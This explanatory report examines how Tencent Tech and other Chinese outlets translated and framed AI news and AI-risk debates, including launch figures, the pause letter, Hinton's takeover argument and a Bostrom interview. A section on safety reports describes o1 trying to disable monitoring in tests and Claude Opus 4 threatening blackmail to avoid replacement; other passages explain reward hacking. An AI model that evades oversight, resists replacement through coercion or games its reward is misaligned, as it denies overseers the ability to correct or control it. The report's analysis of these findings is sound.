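# Tencent Tech's coverage of frontier AI and AI risk debates, 2023 to 2025

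## What Tencent Tech is and how its AI articles are made

Tencent Tech (腾讯科技) is the technology news outlet of Tencent, the Shenzhen internet company behind the messaging app WeChat. Since OpenAI released ChatGPT in November 2022, the outlet's articles on artificial intelligence have included news of new models, interviews by its own reporters (including one with the philosopher Nick Bostrom in 2026), and Chinese versions of interviews that Western AI leaders gave elsewhere. These Chinese versions are one way for readers in China who do not follow English-language podcasts to come across the argument that advanced AI could be dangerous.

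Tencent Tech is part of Tencent News, which belongs to the company's content division, the Platform and Content Group. It publishes its articles on the Tencent News app and website and through an official account on WeChat, which users can subscribe to inside the app. Other sites reprint some of them. The most useful of these sites for researching past coverage is 36Kr, a separate technology media company listed on Nasdaq since 2019. 36Kr counts more than 33 million followers across its channels, and over 800 of its articles passed 100,000 reads in 2024, so a reprint there can reach people who never open Tencent's own app.

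The outlet's English name can cause confusion. Geopolitechs' *Kai-Fu Lee's latest remarks on LLM and China's AI industry*, an English digest of one of the outlet's interviews, calls it "Tencent Technology". BestHub's *Tencent Tech* page is for a different account, which Tencent runs for software developers. A typical article from that account explains how a mini-game's servers grew to handle 100 million daily players.

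The Tencent Research Institute (腾讯研究院), the company's policy and industry research arm, is easier to confuse with the news outlet because it also publishes on AI. Its dean, Jason Si (司晓), is a Tencent vice president whose biography at CUHK Law (2026) describes long work on internet law, economics and public policy. The institute publishes a daily digest of ten AI developments meant to be read in three to five minutes, a weekly list of fifty keywords and a series of short explanatory videos. Its staff also write about Tencent's own models. In *大模型发展趋势及腾讯公司自主创新实践* ("Development trends of large models and Tencent's independent innovation practice"), published in a Chinese Academy of Sciences journal, Si (2024) presented the company's Hunyuan models as a breakthrough. Anyone who attributes the article to Tencent Tech will mistake an executive's account of his employer's product for journalism.

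AI未来指北 is Tencent Tech's AI column. The name, roughly "guide to the AI future", is a pun on 指南, the ordinary word for a guide, which literally means "pointing south"; 指北 means "pointing north". There is no reliable list of the column's writers and editors, and bylines can show only who worked on individual pieces, not who ran the column. There is also no firm date for its first article, and it is unclear whether the column has kept to one format.

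Many Tencent Tech articles survive only as reprints, so their credit lines matter more than usual. The fullest ones name the WeChat account, the editor and the writer. Huxiu, another Chinese technology site, gave all three when it reprinted an article on a Tencent office product by 降噪NoNoise (2026), *WorkBuddy里的腾讯棋局* ("Tencent's chess game in WorkBuddy"). When a credit line names only the account, readers cannot tell whether the writer was a staff reporter or a freelance translator. The reprints are also a skewed sample. 36Kr's editors chose which articles to reprint, so counting the ones on 36Kr cannot establish how much of Tencent Tech's coverage dealt with AI risk, or whether that share rose or fell.

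### From a foreign interview to a Chinese article

Some of the outlet's AI articles are original reporting. For example, Tencent Tech interviewed Kai-Fu Lee, founder of the Chinese model developer 01.AI, at a conference of the Beijing Academy of Artificial Intelligence. In the digest by Geopolitechs, Lee argues that only authoritative benchmarks show a model's real strength, and that heavy promotion is "wasting money" unless the product can keep its users. Other articles are compiled translations (编译), in which a Chinese editor works from a foreign interviewer's material and has no say in the questions. The editor translates, cuts and rearranges the material, and usually adds new headings and a summary.

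Tencent Tech's working drafts are not public, so this example is invented. Suppose the head of an American AI company talks for two hours on a podcast. Around the ninetieth minute, the host asks about danger. The guest says there is perhaps a one in ten chance that people will lose control of AI systems, that the figure is a guess, and that more research should lower it. The host objects that one in ten sounds far too high, and the guest partly agrees.

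An editor in China first has to pick this podcast over the others that week, and a famous guest helps. The translator then has about 18,000 spoken words to work through. Hedges are the hard part, because "perhaps" and "a guess" need a Chinese counterpart every time they occur, and leaving one out turns an estimate into a finding. Cutting does more damage, because an article of 5,000 Chinese characters has room for only about 3,000 English words' worth of talk, so five-sixths of the conversation has to go. The host's objection is an obvious cut, since readers came for the guest, and the guest's partial retreat goes with it. The editor groups what is left by theme, which may move the ninetieth minute to the opening. A list of key points at the top then reduces the answer to one line, and the headline shortens it further to something like "10% chance of losing control", a number the guest did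 give. Each of these steps is ordinary editing, and an editor could take them all without meaning to mislead.

Huxiu's reprint of the WorkBuddy article carries the writer's figurative title and a plainer one for search engines, about the product's fast rise and uncertain commercial prospects. The description that goes with the second title places that rise in 2025, but according to the article itself, WorkBuddy was still a side project of a dozen or so people in March 2026. Readers who found the article through a search engine therefore saw a wrong year that didn't come from its writer.

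36Kr's machine-translated English is the last step in the chain and the weakest evidence of what Tencent Tech published. Where the original interview was in English, the machine is translating a Chinese translation back into English, so quotation marks do not mean that the speaker used those words. The meaning of slang and technical terms can also be lost. In *回应“做AI慢了”质疑，腾讯汤道生：熬得久比起得早更重要*, an essay on AI strategy, Dowson Tong (汤道生), the head of Tencent's cloud business, recalls a crayfish (小龙虾) that stirred up the whole industry at the start of the year. Chinese readers would recognise this as OpenClaw, an AI agent (software that carries out tasks as well as answering questions), but a literal translation hides the reference from English readers. The same essay uses 对齐, the standard Chinese term for alignment (making an AI system pursue the aims its developers or users intend), to mean fitting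 a product to its users' habits.

AI-generated text can also contain simple factual errors. Caixin's *Tencent Bets Its AI Future on 28-Year-Old From OpenAI* (2026) carries a digest under its human-written opening, marked as AI-generated and for reference only. The digest dates one blog post by the researcher Yao Shunyu to April 2024 in one passage and in another to April 2026, which was after the article itself came out in January 2026. The post was published in April 2025. One summary from another outlet doesn't show how often 36Kr's translated English pages contain errors, but it is reason enough to check any date or figure in them against the Chinese.

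### The owner's business and the state's rules

Tencent builds and sells the technology that Tencent Tech writes about. Its own family of large models, Hunyuan (混元), supports several hundred applications inside the company, according to Tong. Tencent also uses models from DeepSeek, a Chinese start-up whose R1 model drew worldwide attention in January 2025. *China's Tencent says its trialling own AI reasoning model alongside DeepSeek* (Lin, 2025) reports that in February Tencent began letting selected users of its Yuanbao chatbot choose between DeepSeek and Hunyuan's reasoning model. WeChat, which has more than a billion monthly users, was testing access to DeepSeek at the same time. On the day of Tencent's announcement, South Korea removed DeepSeek's chatbot from its app stores pending a security review, after similar moves in Italy, Taiwan, Australia and some American states. By early 2025,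 then, DeepSeek was both a rival to Tencent's model team and a supplier to its products, and a critical article about DeepSeek's handling of personal data would also have concerned Tencent's own services.

Tencent's stake in AI has grown since then. In December 2025 it appointed Yao, a former OpenAI researcher, as chief AI scientist and put him in charge of a new department for large language models, Caixin reported. The small side team behind WorkBuddy, an AI agent for office workers, grew to about a hundred people within months in 2026, and 降噪NoNoise cites a media estimate that WorkBuddy's outdoor advertising in four cities cost close to 100 million yuan. Tong admitted to some anxiety over the common view that Tencent had been slow in AI, and partly blamed the delay on a severe shortage of computing power.

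There is no public evidence that Tencent's managers have ordered, softened or killed a Tencent Tech article about AI, and the team that builds its Hunyuan models belongs to a different division, the Technology Engineering Group. Tencent's ownership is still a reason to check whether an article discloses it, especially when the article praises Hunyuan or reports a competitor's failure.

The second constraint is legal. In May 2017 the Cyberspace Administration of China, the national internet regulator, issued the Provisions for the Administration of Internet News Information Services (互联网新闻信息服务管理规定), which took effect that June. Article 2 defines news information as reports and commentary on sudden incidents and on public affairs, including politics, the economy, military affairs and diplomacy. Under Article 5 a site needs a licence to gather, edit and publish such news, to repost it, or to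 run a platform that spreads it. Only news organisations, companies they control, and bodies under the authorities in charge of news and propaganda may apply for a licence to gather, edit and publish news (Article 6). Article 8 bars private capital from newsgathering and editing. A privately controlled company such as Tencent can therefore repost news from approved outlets but cannot do its own reporting on public affairs. When it reposts, it must give the source, the original author, the original headline and the editor's real name, and must not distort the headline's meaning or the content (Article 15).

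It is less clear how far the rule applies to technology journalism. A report on American chip export controls or a new Chinese AI regulation is much closer to politics or diplomacy than a conversation with a founder about chatbots, such as the one with Lee. It would make sense for a commercial outlet to favor product news and interviews, where the legal risk is lower, and translated podcasts fit that pattern. This is an inference from the rule's wording, though, and audience demand and low cost would also explain the choice.

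### One word for safety and security

Chinese uses one word, 安全 (*anquan*), for both "safety" and "security". The sentence 这家公司很重视AI安全 can mean that the company takes AI safety seriously and worries about what its models might do, or that it takes AI security seriously and guards its systems and data against thieves and hackers. A reader has to tell which from the surrounding sentences. When Tong lists 安全 among the demands of business customers, it appears next to "sensitive data" and "access permissions", so it plainly means security. A headline lacks this context, but a translation program still has to choose one English word, so an article about leaked customer records can look like part of the debate on AI risk.

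### Four questions for reading an article

Because many people handle an article between the speaker and the reader, it helps to ask the same few questions of every piece. The first is which risk the article names. "Danger" in an AI story may mean fraud, lost jobs, leaked data, loss of control (where people can no longer correct or stop a system) or existential risk (the possibility of human extinction or of permanent, drastic damage to humanity's future). It may also have nothing to do with harm from AI. The "life-or-death moment" in the headline of 第一财经's *“浪已经杀过来了”，腾讯发文：已到生死存亡时刻* (2026) refers to commercial survival, and the article covers a Tencent management meeting on how to seize opportunities in AI and reorganise the company.

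The source of a claim about risk can also be hard to identify. In a compiled interview, the claim may come from the guest, the original host, or the Chinese editor who wrote the headings, and the three have different knowledge and interests. A laboratory head who warns about AI, for example, is also selling it. Authorship can be unclear even in a signed essay. Tong discloses at the start of his that he wrote it with an AI system, which had gone through years of his speeches and notes, and the piece ran under Tencent Cloud's name.

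The third question is whether the article includes a reply to the claims it reports. 降噪NoNoise repeats Tencent's claim that WorkBuddy is the most widely used service of its kind in China, then gives readers a reason to doubt it by asking how many of those users will stay and pay. A missing reply is harder to judge in a compiled interview, because the host may have raised an objection that the editor cut, and readers can only find out from the original recording.

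The last check is whether the headline matches the text in the strength of its verb, any numbers, and the named speaker. The life-or-death headline names "Tencent" as the speaker. According to 第一财经, the original document was a note on the company's culture account about a meeting the week before, and the copy on Sina's finance site was two steps removed from that note. Readers of a Tencent Tech article on 36Kr also need to find out whether Tencent Tech wrote the headline.

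## Which interviews with Western AI leaders it translated, and how it edited them

It is hard to confirm that Tencent Tech published any translated interview with a Western AI leader. The most likely candidates are three Chinese articles that 36Kr carried in 2025. One, from July, covers a conversation between Geoffrey Hinton, who won the 2024 Nobel Prize in Physics for his early work on AI, and Nick Frosst, a co-founder of the AI company Cohere. Another July article features Demis Hassabis, the head of Google DeepMind. In the third, from November, OpenAI co-founder Ilya Sutskever talks to the podcaster Dwarkesh Patel. All three have only the byline 36氪的朋友们 ("friends of 36Kr"), which doesn't identify the outlet that translated them. Tencent Tech or someone else could have written the headings and made the cuts, so the articles aren't evidence of how Tencent Tech edits.

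Searches turned up no confirmed Tencent Tech translations of interviews with Sam Altman of OpenAI, Dario Amodei of Anthropic, or the researchers Yoshua Bengio and Yann LeCun. Some may still exist, because search engines find little of what Chinese media publish inside WeChat, and sites that reprint articles can drop the credit line.

*A Conversation with AI Founder Sienowski* (Zhang, 2023) is an interview with Terrence Sejnowski, who developed the Boltzmann machine (an early neural network) with Hinton in the 1980s. Futu, an online broker with a news service, carries an English version dated 31 May 2023, which credits Tencent Technology as the source and Zhang Xiaojun as the author. Zhang appears to have interviewed Sejnowski for the outlet, which would make the article original reporting and not a translated podcast. The English is rough. The title misspells Sejnowski's name, and "connectionism",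 the school of thought behind neural networks, is translated as "connectivism".

This report has no confirmed Tencent Tech translation to compare with a recording, so any account of Tencent Tech's own cuts would be guesswork. Two translations from other publishers can show how editing changes conversations about AI. One is a Chinese version of an American podcast. The other is an English version of a Chinese panel, published with both a selection of highlights and a longer text, so readers can see what the editor left out of the highlights.

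### Bill Gates and Sam Altman in Chinese

On 11 January 2024, Bill Gates released an episode of his podcast *Unconfuse Me* with Altman as the guest. By the next day, the Chinese financial news site Wallstreetcn had published a translation, *全文来了！当比尔·盖茨对话奥特曼* (2024), and billed it as the full text. The translation introduces Altman as the hottest AI leader of the moment, which explains why an editor would choose him.

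The translated opening of the conversation follows the recording almost line by line, including the greetings. Gates's introduction contains a small error. In English, he says he was completely surprised when Altman was, "at least briefly", let go as chief executive. The Chinese applies "briefly" to the surprise, so Gates sounds startled only for a moment. The error is harmless here, but in a sentence about risk, the same mistake could attach a qualification to the wrong claim.

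The summary at the top changes more. In the podcast, Altman says of current systems that "these are the stupidest the models will ever be", meaning they will only improve. The summary renders this as "existing AI models will all become stupid models", which a hurried reader could take to mean that they will get worse. It then includes a question about where humanity should go once AI matures and a list of three possible milestones for the next two years: better reasoning and reliability, the ability to handle several kinds of media, and personalisation. Altman mentioned media first but then said reasoning was perhaps the most important area, so it is fair to list reasoning first, and the summary keeps the "perhaps".

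The summary includes a forecast of product improvements and a question about human purpose, but leaves out regulation. Altman, the head of OpenAI, told Gates that the most powerful future systems might need a global regulator, and offered the International Atomic Energy Agency as one model. Wallstreetcn's introduction mentions regulation only as one of four topics.

A Wallstreetcn editor may not have written the summary. The surviving copy is on the site of another broker, Longport, which places the label of its AI summarising tool directly above the summary.

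### A Beijing panel in English

In late March 2024 the Chinese science platform 知识分子 ("The Intellectual") held a panel on AI in Beijing. The speakers were Xue Lan, a Tsinghua University professor who advises the government; Zhang Hongjiang, a founding chairman of the Beijing Academy of Artificial Intelligence; and Li Hang, head of research at ByteDance. The palaeontologist Zhou Zhonghe moderated. *Where Does China Stand in the AI Wave?* (Bit Wise, 2024) translates the discussion for ChinaTalk, an English-language newsletter about China and technology. Bit Wise is the pen name of a contributor who specialises in Chinese AI policy.

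The order of the English highlights reflects that specialism. Zhou opened the panel in Beijing with a question about Sora, the video generator that OpenAI had announced the month before, but Sora comes sixth in the highlights. Open-source models come first, because of their bearing on legislation, and spending on AI safety comes second. There, Zhang Hongjiang repeats a figure from a closed-door meeting, that 95 per cent of research and development spending on nuclear plant equipment goes into safety. Zhang suggests that AI developers should spend 10 or 15 per cent on safety, since AI "may also lead to human extinction".

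The cuts also make the panel sound more certain about Sora. In the highlights, Zhang says the system has shown an ability to understand the physical world. The highlights omit three qualifications from the longer text. Zhang first points out that OpenAI had released about 40 demonstration videos but not the model itself. Zhou objects that Sora seems only to imitate what it has seen. Li mostly agrees with Zhang but adds that Sora doesn't accurately recognise a car or a road as an object and "just processes pixels and data". Bit Wise kept a different objection, LeCun's view that training on large amounts of text cannot produce human-level intelligence, along with Li's partial sympathy for LeCun.

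The longer text has problems of its own. ChinaTalk warns readers that a machine helped translate it and that a person checked it only for obvious errors. Zhang defends Sora by quoting the physicist Richard Feynman, whose line was "What I cannot create, I do not understand." Translated into Chinese and back, the quotation reads "I have no way of understanding things I can't create". Elsewhere, Zhang is quoted as saying that developers do not tell the model "the AI-specific laws of physics". The hyphen is a mistake. Zhang meant that nobody gives the AI specific physical laws, because it learns them from video.

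In the English translation, Zhang says that "security and safety issues" are inevitable whether or not a model is open source. The original Chinese probably had the single word 安全, which covers both safety and security. Giving both meanings is sensible when the context doesn't settle which one the speaker meant, but it attributes to Zhang a distinction that may not have been in the original.

ChinaTalk is a newsletter for policy readers and Tencent Tech is a mass-market outlet, so the comparison doesn't show what Tencent Tech would have put first. It does show how much an editor's interests can change a discussion's emphasis without changing anyone's opinions. It also shows the value of publishing the longer text and a link to the original, so that readers can find the missing qualifications.

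### News value or an interest in risk

The simplest explanation for why Tencent Tech translated these interviews is that Altman and Hinton are famous, their interviews are free to watch, and readers click on them. Some editors may also think the dangers of AI matter and look for speakers who will talk about them.

The best general evidence of the practice comes from Bit Wise, which reports that when someone as well known as Altman, Bengio or the Berkeley computer scientist Stuart Russell gives an interview, several outlets in China quickly publish a translation and commentary. Much less is passed from Chinese to English, because few English speakers follow what Chinese intellectuals think about governing AI. The remark is a single sentence introducing an article on another subject, and it names no outlets and gives no counts. It makes it more likely that Tencent Tech took part, but doesn't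 show that it did.

The three names could support either explanation. Bengio and Russell have both spent years warning about advanced AI, and neither has a chatbot to promote, so product news can't explain an interest in them. But Bengio won the Turing Award, computing's highest honour, and Russell co-wrote the standard AI textbook, so an editor with no interest in risk would still have reason to translate them. The observation is also biased, because a contributor who follows AI policy is more likely to notice translations about governance than about new phones.

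The two explanations predict different editorial choices. An editor chasing news would choose whoever is famous that week, publish quickly and put products and forecasts at the top. An editor interested in risk would sometimes choose obscure safety researchers, cover risk even when it isn't in the news, and give warnings more prominence than they had in the original conversation. Wallstreetcn's handling of Altman fits the first pattern in every respect. The ChinaTalk highlights are closer to the second, at least in moving safety nearer the top.

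Tencent Tech's interview with Sejnowski is harder to interpret. Zhang mentions in the opening lines that Sejnowski and Hinton had recently discussed "AI threat theory" in private many times, so Zhang may have had a real interest in the argument. But Hinton had left Google at the start of that month, May 2023, to speak freely about the dangers of AI, and newspapers around the world had covered it. A reporter who cared only about news would also have asked Hinton's old collaborator about the threat.

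Prominent warnings in a translation may also come straight from the speaker. The uncredited July article on 36Kr probably came from Hinton and Frosst's joint appearance at the University of Toronto during Toronto Tech Week in June 2025. A University of Toronto (2025) listing for what seems to be the same event advertised a conversation about the opportunities and obligations of building a new AI business, but Hinton's lecture had a rather different focus. The University of Toronto's *Geoffrey Hinton discusses promise and perils of AI at Toronto Tech Week* raises the question near the top of whether AI could outsmart and outmanoeuvre humans, and highlights two of Hinton's contentions: that large language models really understand language, and that AI could threaten humanity's existence. Hinton debated Frosst after the lecture.

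If a Chinese article on that event had headings about AI taking over, they would therefore reflect Hinton's argument, and the university's publicists chose a similar emphasis. It would be more informative to compare how much of the recording and how much of the Chinese text each man's argument takes up. If an editor kept Hinton's warnings and cut most of Frosst's replies, that would suggest a preference for alarm, though possibly only because alarm attracts readers. The university streamed the event worldwide, so anyone who identifies the Chinese article's source could make the comparison.

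Some people in China were interested in AI risk beyond celebrity interviews. All four people on the Beijing panel had also attended an international AI safety meeting in the city that month, where they worked with Western scientists on a statement about red lines for AI. An editor who wanted to cover risk could have expected at least some readers to be interested. But news value is enough to explain the little that is known about Tencent Tech's choice of speakers, and no confirmed translation yet is evidence of a further motive.

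## How it reported new models and arguments about AI risk

Too few of Tencent Tech's reports on the releases of GPT-4, o1 and DeepSeek-R1 are accessible to show how much space it gave to capability, price, competition with China and safety tests. The same is true of its reports on the OpenAI board crisis of November 2023, the break-up of OpenAI's superalignment team in 2024 and the October 2025 statement against building superintelligence. Its confirmed original work on these subjects is mostly interviews: Lee on benchmarks, Sejnowski in May 2023 and Bostrom in June 2026.

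Other Chinese outlets covered some of the same launches and warnings. Their articles show the choices a Chinese editor faced and the mistakes to look for in any Tencent Tech articles found later, but they can't substitute for Tencent Tech's own coverage.

### Model launches and safety figures

OpenAI released GPT-4 on 14 March 2023. Three days later Fortune China, the Chinese edition of the American business magazine, published *OpenAI的首席科学家表示,有了GPT-4,该公司就有了“实现魔法的配方”* (2023). The headline quotes OpenAI's chief scientist as saying that the company now had a "recipe for magic", but the article is more cautious. It opens by saying that the model can take in images as well as text, and immediately adds that only users of Be My Eyes, an app for blind and partially sighted people, could try the image feature so far. It reports that GPT-4 got excellent marks in a mock bar exam and full marks in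 several American college-level subjects, but did badly in English literature and composition, and that machine-learning experts were already questioning whether the exam results were as impressive as they looked.

Fortune China turns to safety after discussing the exams. It reports OpenAI's claim that GPT-4 was 40% more likely than its predecessor to give factual answers, and less likely to produce toxic text or dangerous advice. It then warns about reliability and misuse, saying that the model still invents things, behaves unpredictably and can help people spread false information.

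The 40% figure is accurate but lacks context. In its launch announcement, OpenAI said the number came from an internal test of questions designed to trip models up. A reader of the Chinese report could easily think it applied to everyday questions.

OpenAI released GPT-5 in August 2025. According to OpenAI's *Introducing GPT-5*, the model's responses were about 45% less likely to contain a factual error than GPT-4o's. When GPT-5 reasoned before answering, its responses were about 80% less likely to contain one than those of o3, an earlier reasoning model. Both results came from prompts typical of ChatGPT's traffic, with web search on. The headline "80% fewer errors" would omit the comparison with o3 and the use of reasoning and web search.

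The two launches also used different kinds of percentage. GPT-4's 40% measured the increase in correct answers, while GPT-5's 45% measured the reduction in errors. If a model improves from 50 correct answers in a hundred to 70, it is 40% more likely to be right and makes 40% fewer errors. If it improves from 90 to 95, it is only about 6% more likely to be right but makes half as many errors. An article that compared the two launch figures as if they measured the same progress would mislead its readers, even if it copied both correctly.

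Hinton gave a less flattering account of GPT-5 in *Hinton Tells Me That Maternal Instincts Are Key to Preventing AI Takeover*, an interview with the Chinese business outlet TMTPost from its 2025 T-EDGE conference. He had asked the model whether Geoffrey Hinton won the Nobel Prize. It answered no, told him he was thinking of the Turing Award, and corrected the mistake only after searching the web. The exchange illustrates why a news report should mention that OpenAI's average assumed web search, though one conversation can't refute an average over many prompts. Hinton was disappointed with GPT-5 and thought the step from GPT-3.5 to GPT-4 had been much larger, but he didn't conclude that progress had stalled.

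To cover loss of control, which has little to do with factual errors, a reporter has to read further into the developers' safety reports. OpenAI's December 2024 report on o1 includes tests by Apollo Research in which the model had a goal to pursue and came across signs that it would be monitored and shut down. It tried to switch off the monitoring in about 5% of runs. Anthropic's May 2025 report on Claude Opus 4 describes a test set in a fictional company, where emails reveal that a new system will soon replace the model and that the engineer in charge is having an affair. Claude threatened to expose the affair in 84% of runs, even when the emails described its successor as more capable and sharing its values.

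Anthropic had designed the scenario so that the model could either use blackmail or accept being replaced. "AI blackmails engineer" is therefore a fair summary of the transcript, but it poorly describes how the product behaves in an office. Any article on Opus 4, from Tencent Tech or anyone else, needs at least a sentence explaining the set-up.

### The pause letter in Wenhui Daily

In late March 2023 the Future of Life Institute, an American non-profit, published an open letter calling on laboratories to stop training systems more powerful than GPT-4 for at least six months. More than a thousand people signed, including Zeng Yi, a Chinese scientist who heads an AI ethics centre at the Chinese Academy of Sciences. Huang Tiejun, a leader of the Beijing Academy of Artificial Intelligence, also signed, according to Logogram's English-language essay *What do Chinese scientists think about risks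 from AI?*.

On 12 May, shortly after Hinton left Google, the state-owned Shanghai newspaper Wenhui Daily gave the subject a full page. Shen Qiusha's interview with Zeng and accompanying report (Wenhui Daily, 2023) are a useful comparison for Tencent Tech, which published its interview with Sejnowski less than three weeks later.

Zeng calls the pause necessary because companies were rushing into large models while hardly anyone talked about preventing the risks, though he doubts that six months would be enough. He ranks the threat from AI alongside climate change and thinks it may be more urgent. He sounds like Hinton on these points, but he also insists that current AI is an information-processing tool that looks intelligent but has no real understanding. His immediate worries are fake content that destroys trust, and institutions that hand decisions to a machine that can't bear responsibility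 for them. His support for the pause therefore doesn't depend on a belief that AI is about to escape human control. When Shen asks whether people can keep AI a tool forever, Zeng answers that there is no choice, then turns to testing, ethical rules and legislation.

In the interview, Zeng warns that fast development can turn potential risks into 实存风险 within weeks. In context, the phrase means risks that are real and present. A translation program could plausibly produce "existential risks", since 实存 is also a philosophical term for existence. Zeng would then appear to predict that humanity's survival might be at risk within weeks.

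Shen's longer report opens with reasons for alarm. Hinton, who once thought the danger was remote, had come to see it as serious and fairly close, though he considered it naive to expect development to stop. He said people at least know they should cut carbon emissions to address climate change, but don't know where to begin with AI. Liang Zheng of Tsinghua University adds the "Collingridge dilemma", in which regulators can't foresee a technology's effects before it exists, and by the time they can see them, changing course is expensive or too late. Liang takes comfort from the history of the car, which got brakes before it reached a mass market and airbags a century later, though he concedes that AI is moving much faster.

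Tencent Tech then gives the sceptics more space. Zeng argues that when a user tells a chatbot "I'm unhappy" and it asks how it can help, it has only connected one piece of text with another. It has no concept of itself, so it can't put itself in someone else's place or feel empathy. Zhang Weiqiang of RealAI, a company that grew out of Tsinghua, attributes chatbots' wild statements to technical defects and sees no sign of self-awareness in them. Liang compares intelligence to a ball. AlphaGo, the program that beat the best human Go players, covered a pinpoint of it, and large language models cover the surface but are still far from the core.

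RealAI sells tools for detecting AI-generated content and finding weaknesses in models, and Shen describes it as a "shield" company. Zhang calls today's systems "second-generation AI". Logogram traces this scheme to Zhang Bo, a founder of the field in China and RealAI's chief scientist. Two of the page's sceptics therefore have Tsinghua connections, and one has a commercial interest.

Shen's reading of the letter itself is more surprising. Shen claims that the signatories weren't worried about AI soon surpassing human intelligence, but feared that it would strip human life of meaning and break down social relationships. Yet Shen has just paraphrased four questions from the letter, two of which are almost explicitly about loss of control: whether to develop non-human minds that might eventually surpass and replace us, and whether to risk losing control of civilisation. The other two, about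 machines spreading lies and the automation of all jobs, fit Shen's reading better. The page then turns to misuse, with phishing emails and voices cloned from three seconds of audio.

The discussion of jobs is gentler. Zeng suggests that people should take up more creative and emotional work, such as looking after children and the elderly, which would be hardest for AI to replace, but he doesn't say who would pay for it.

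In a note, the editor asks the most dramatic question on the page, which is whether humans will turn out to be a transitional stage in the evolution of silicon-based intelligence. Hinton had suggested much the same thing at a public event on 3 May, but the editor doesn't credit him, so a reader could think the idea came from the newspaper or from Zeng.

Tencent Tech interviewed Sejnowski, an American scientist and old colleague of Hinton's, whereas Wenhui Daily relied on Chinese academics. The interview's term "AI threat theory" is probably a translation of AI威胁论. Chinese officials and newspapers have long used 威胁论 in the phrase "China threat theory", for a view they reject. Calling a fear a "threat theory" can suggest without argument that it is exaggerated, although many writers use the term neutrally.

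### Hinton's case for loss of control

By 2025 Chinese readers could find a much fuller version of Hinton's argument. He spoke at the World AI Conference in Shanghai on 26 July, and Jin and Qian (2025) reported the speech in *'AI Godfather' Geoffrey Hinton Warns About AI Takeover Risks at WAIC* for the English service of the business outlet Yicai.

Hinton argues that an AI agent with a task has a reason to stay switched on, since it can't finish the task otherwise, and a reason to gain more control, since control helps with almost any task. If people tried to turn off a dangerous agent much cleverer than they are, he says, it would talk them out of it as easily as an adult manipulates a three-year-old. He compares the situation to raising a tiger cub. The owner of a grown tiger can get rid of it or train it not to attack, and Hinton believes getting rid of AI is no longer an option.

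Most of the sceptical points in Wenhui Daily don't undermine this argument, because an agent can protect its ability to complete a task without empathy, a sense of self or a human kind of understanding. A sceptic would do better to question whether developers will build agents that pursue goals over long periods, whether those agents will try to avoid being switched off, and whether safeguards that don't depend on an operator the agent could persuade could stop them. Liang's claim that models are far from the core of intelligence does affect the timing, because Hinton's argument depends on agents being cleverer than people.

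Hinton disagrees with Zeng about whether AI models understand. He told TMTPost that a model must understand a question before it can predict the first word of a good answer. He thinks modern systems understand by turning words into large sets of features and learning how those features interact, and that human brains work on the same basic principle.

The Yicai headline fits the speech, since Hinton talked about takeover. Jin and Qian are also careful to attribute his best-known number, a 10 to 20 per cent chance that AI causes human extinction within three decades, to a speech the previous December. The only objection they print is that AI could be switched off, and Hinton answers it himself. They add an exclusive interview in which he argues that governments will cooperate against takeover because none wants it, and that countries should do their own research on making AI benevolent and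 share the results. That was a convenient message for an international conference in China, but it also follows from his argument, since a takeover would hurt every government.

TMTPost separates the risks more clearly. In its article, Hinton says that misuse by bad actors is more urgent, and that he chose to speak about AI takeover because people understood it less well. He proposes giving superintelligent AI something like a mother's instinct to protect her baby. A baby controlling its mother is the only case he knows of in which a less intelligent being controls a more intelligent one. He thinks such an AI would keep the instinct even if it could rewrite its own code, just as most mothers wouldn't choose to stop caring. The article's introduction praises the idea but doesn't explain how engineers would build it.

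In the interview, Hinton also corrects a story that the other two outlets repeat. Shen writes that Hinton left Google to speak freely, and Jin and Qian write much the same. Hinton told TMTPost that he had always planned to retire at 75 and only timed his departure so that he could talk to the New York Times. Shen had likened Hinton's mood to that of Alfred Nobel and Albert Einstein in old age, troubled by what their work had made possible. In 2025 Hinton said he felt no guilt and would make the same choices again with the same knowledge.

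Chinese articles can also use "out of control" (失控) for something milder than a takeover, so a headline containing the word could be about a badly behaved chatbot. Logogram quotes a 2022 speech in which Zhang Bo said that "we have already lost control while machines' intelligence remains so rudimentary". He meant that engineers couldn't reliably predict or correct what neural networks do. He also distinguishes deliberate misuse (滥用) from accidental misuse (误用), and recommends legal limits for the first and thorough testing for the second.

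### The Bostrom interview of June 2026

The clearest confirmed example of Tencent Tech covering the case for serious AI risk is its own interview with Bostrom, whose 2014 book *Superintelligence* did much to bring the subject to a general audience. The interview covers existential risk, the orthogonality thesis and reward hacking. None of these is by itself an argument for catastrophe, and a short Chinese summary can easily conflate them.

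Existential risk, in Bostrom's sense, includes permanent damage short of extinction, such as a regime that nobody can ever overthrow. A common Chinese translation, 生存风险, literally means "survival risk", which leaves out this part of the definition.

Bostrom argued in a 2012 paper that almost any level of intelligence could in principle be combined with almost any final goal, a claim known as the orthogonality thesis. A brilliant system could have the goal of curing cancer or of counting blades of grass. Bostrom uses "intelligence" to mean skill at working out how to reach a goal, and having that skill doesn't mean knowing which goals are worth having. Some philosophers object that a sufficiently intelligent mind would discover moral truths and act on them. Huang expressed a similar hope in 2015, suggesting that a "super brain" would be less "psychologically narrow-minded" than people, though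 Logogram notes that he also wondered whether it would bring angels or devils.

The orthogonality thesis is only about what is possible and doesn't predict that developers will produce a dangerous system. It is compatible with Hinton's maternal AI, since a system's goals could be kind as well as indifferent. To argue that AI is dangerous, Bostrom needs a further claim, that agents with very different goals will tend to seek the same means, such as survival and resources. Hinton's Shanghai speech also starts its argument with this claim.

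Reward hacking is a problem that arises in training. Developers score a model's behaviour and adjust the model so that high-scoring behaviour becomes more common. If the model can raise its score without doing the job, training may teach it the shortcut. In a 2016 OpenAI experiment, a program playing a boat-racing game earned points for hitting targets along the course. It learned to circle in a lagoon and hit the same targets repeatedly, crashing and catching fire, and never finished the race. The program had no hostile intentions; its designers had rewarded it for hitting targets when they wanted it to complete the course.

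The combined argument for concern is that high intelligence doesn't guarantee good goals, training can instil the wrong ones, and with a powerful enough system people might not get a chance to fix the mistake. The evidence for these steps is uneven. Reward hacking has been observed, but permanent loss of control is a forecast, and the example of a boat going round in circles is weak evidence for it. An interviewer pressing Bostrom would ask why developers couldn't find and correct bad goals while their systems were still weak enough to stop.

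Bostrom's conclusion is also hard to fit into a headline. A month before the Tencent Tech interview, he appeared on the American podcast The Most Interesting Thing in AI. According to the description of the episode, *AI Utopia or Catastrophe?* (2026), he argues that people should keep building AI "even at the risk of annihilation". Either "Bostrom warns of human extinction" or "Bostrom backs AI development" would be misleading on its own, because he can think the risk is worth taking without thinking it is small.
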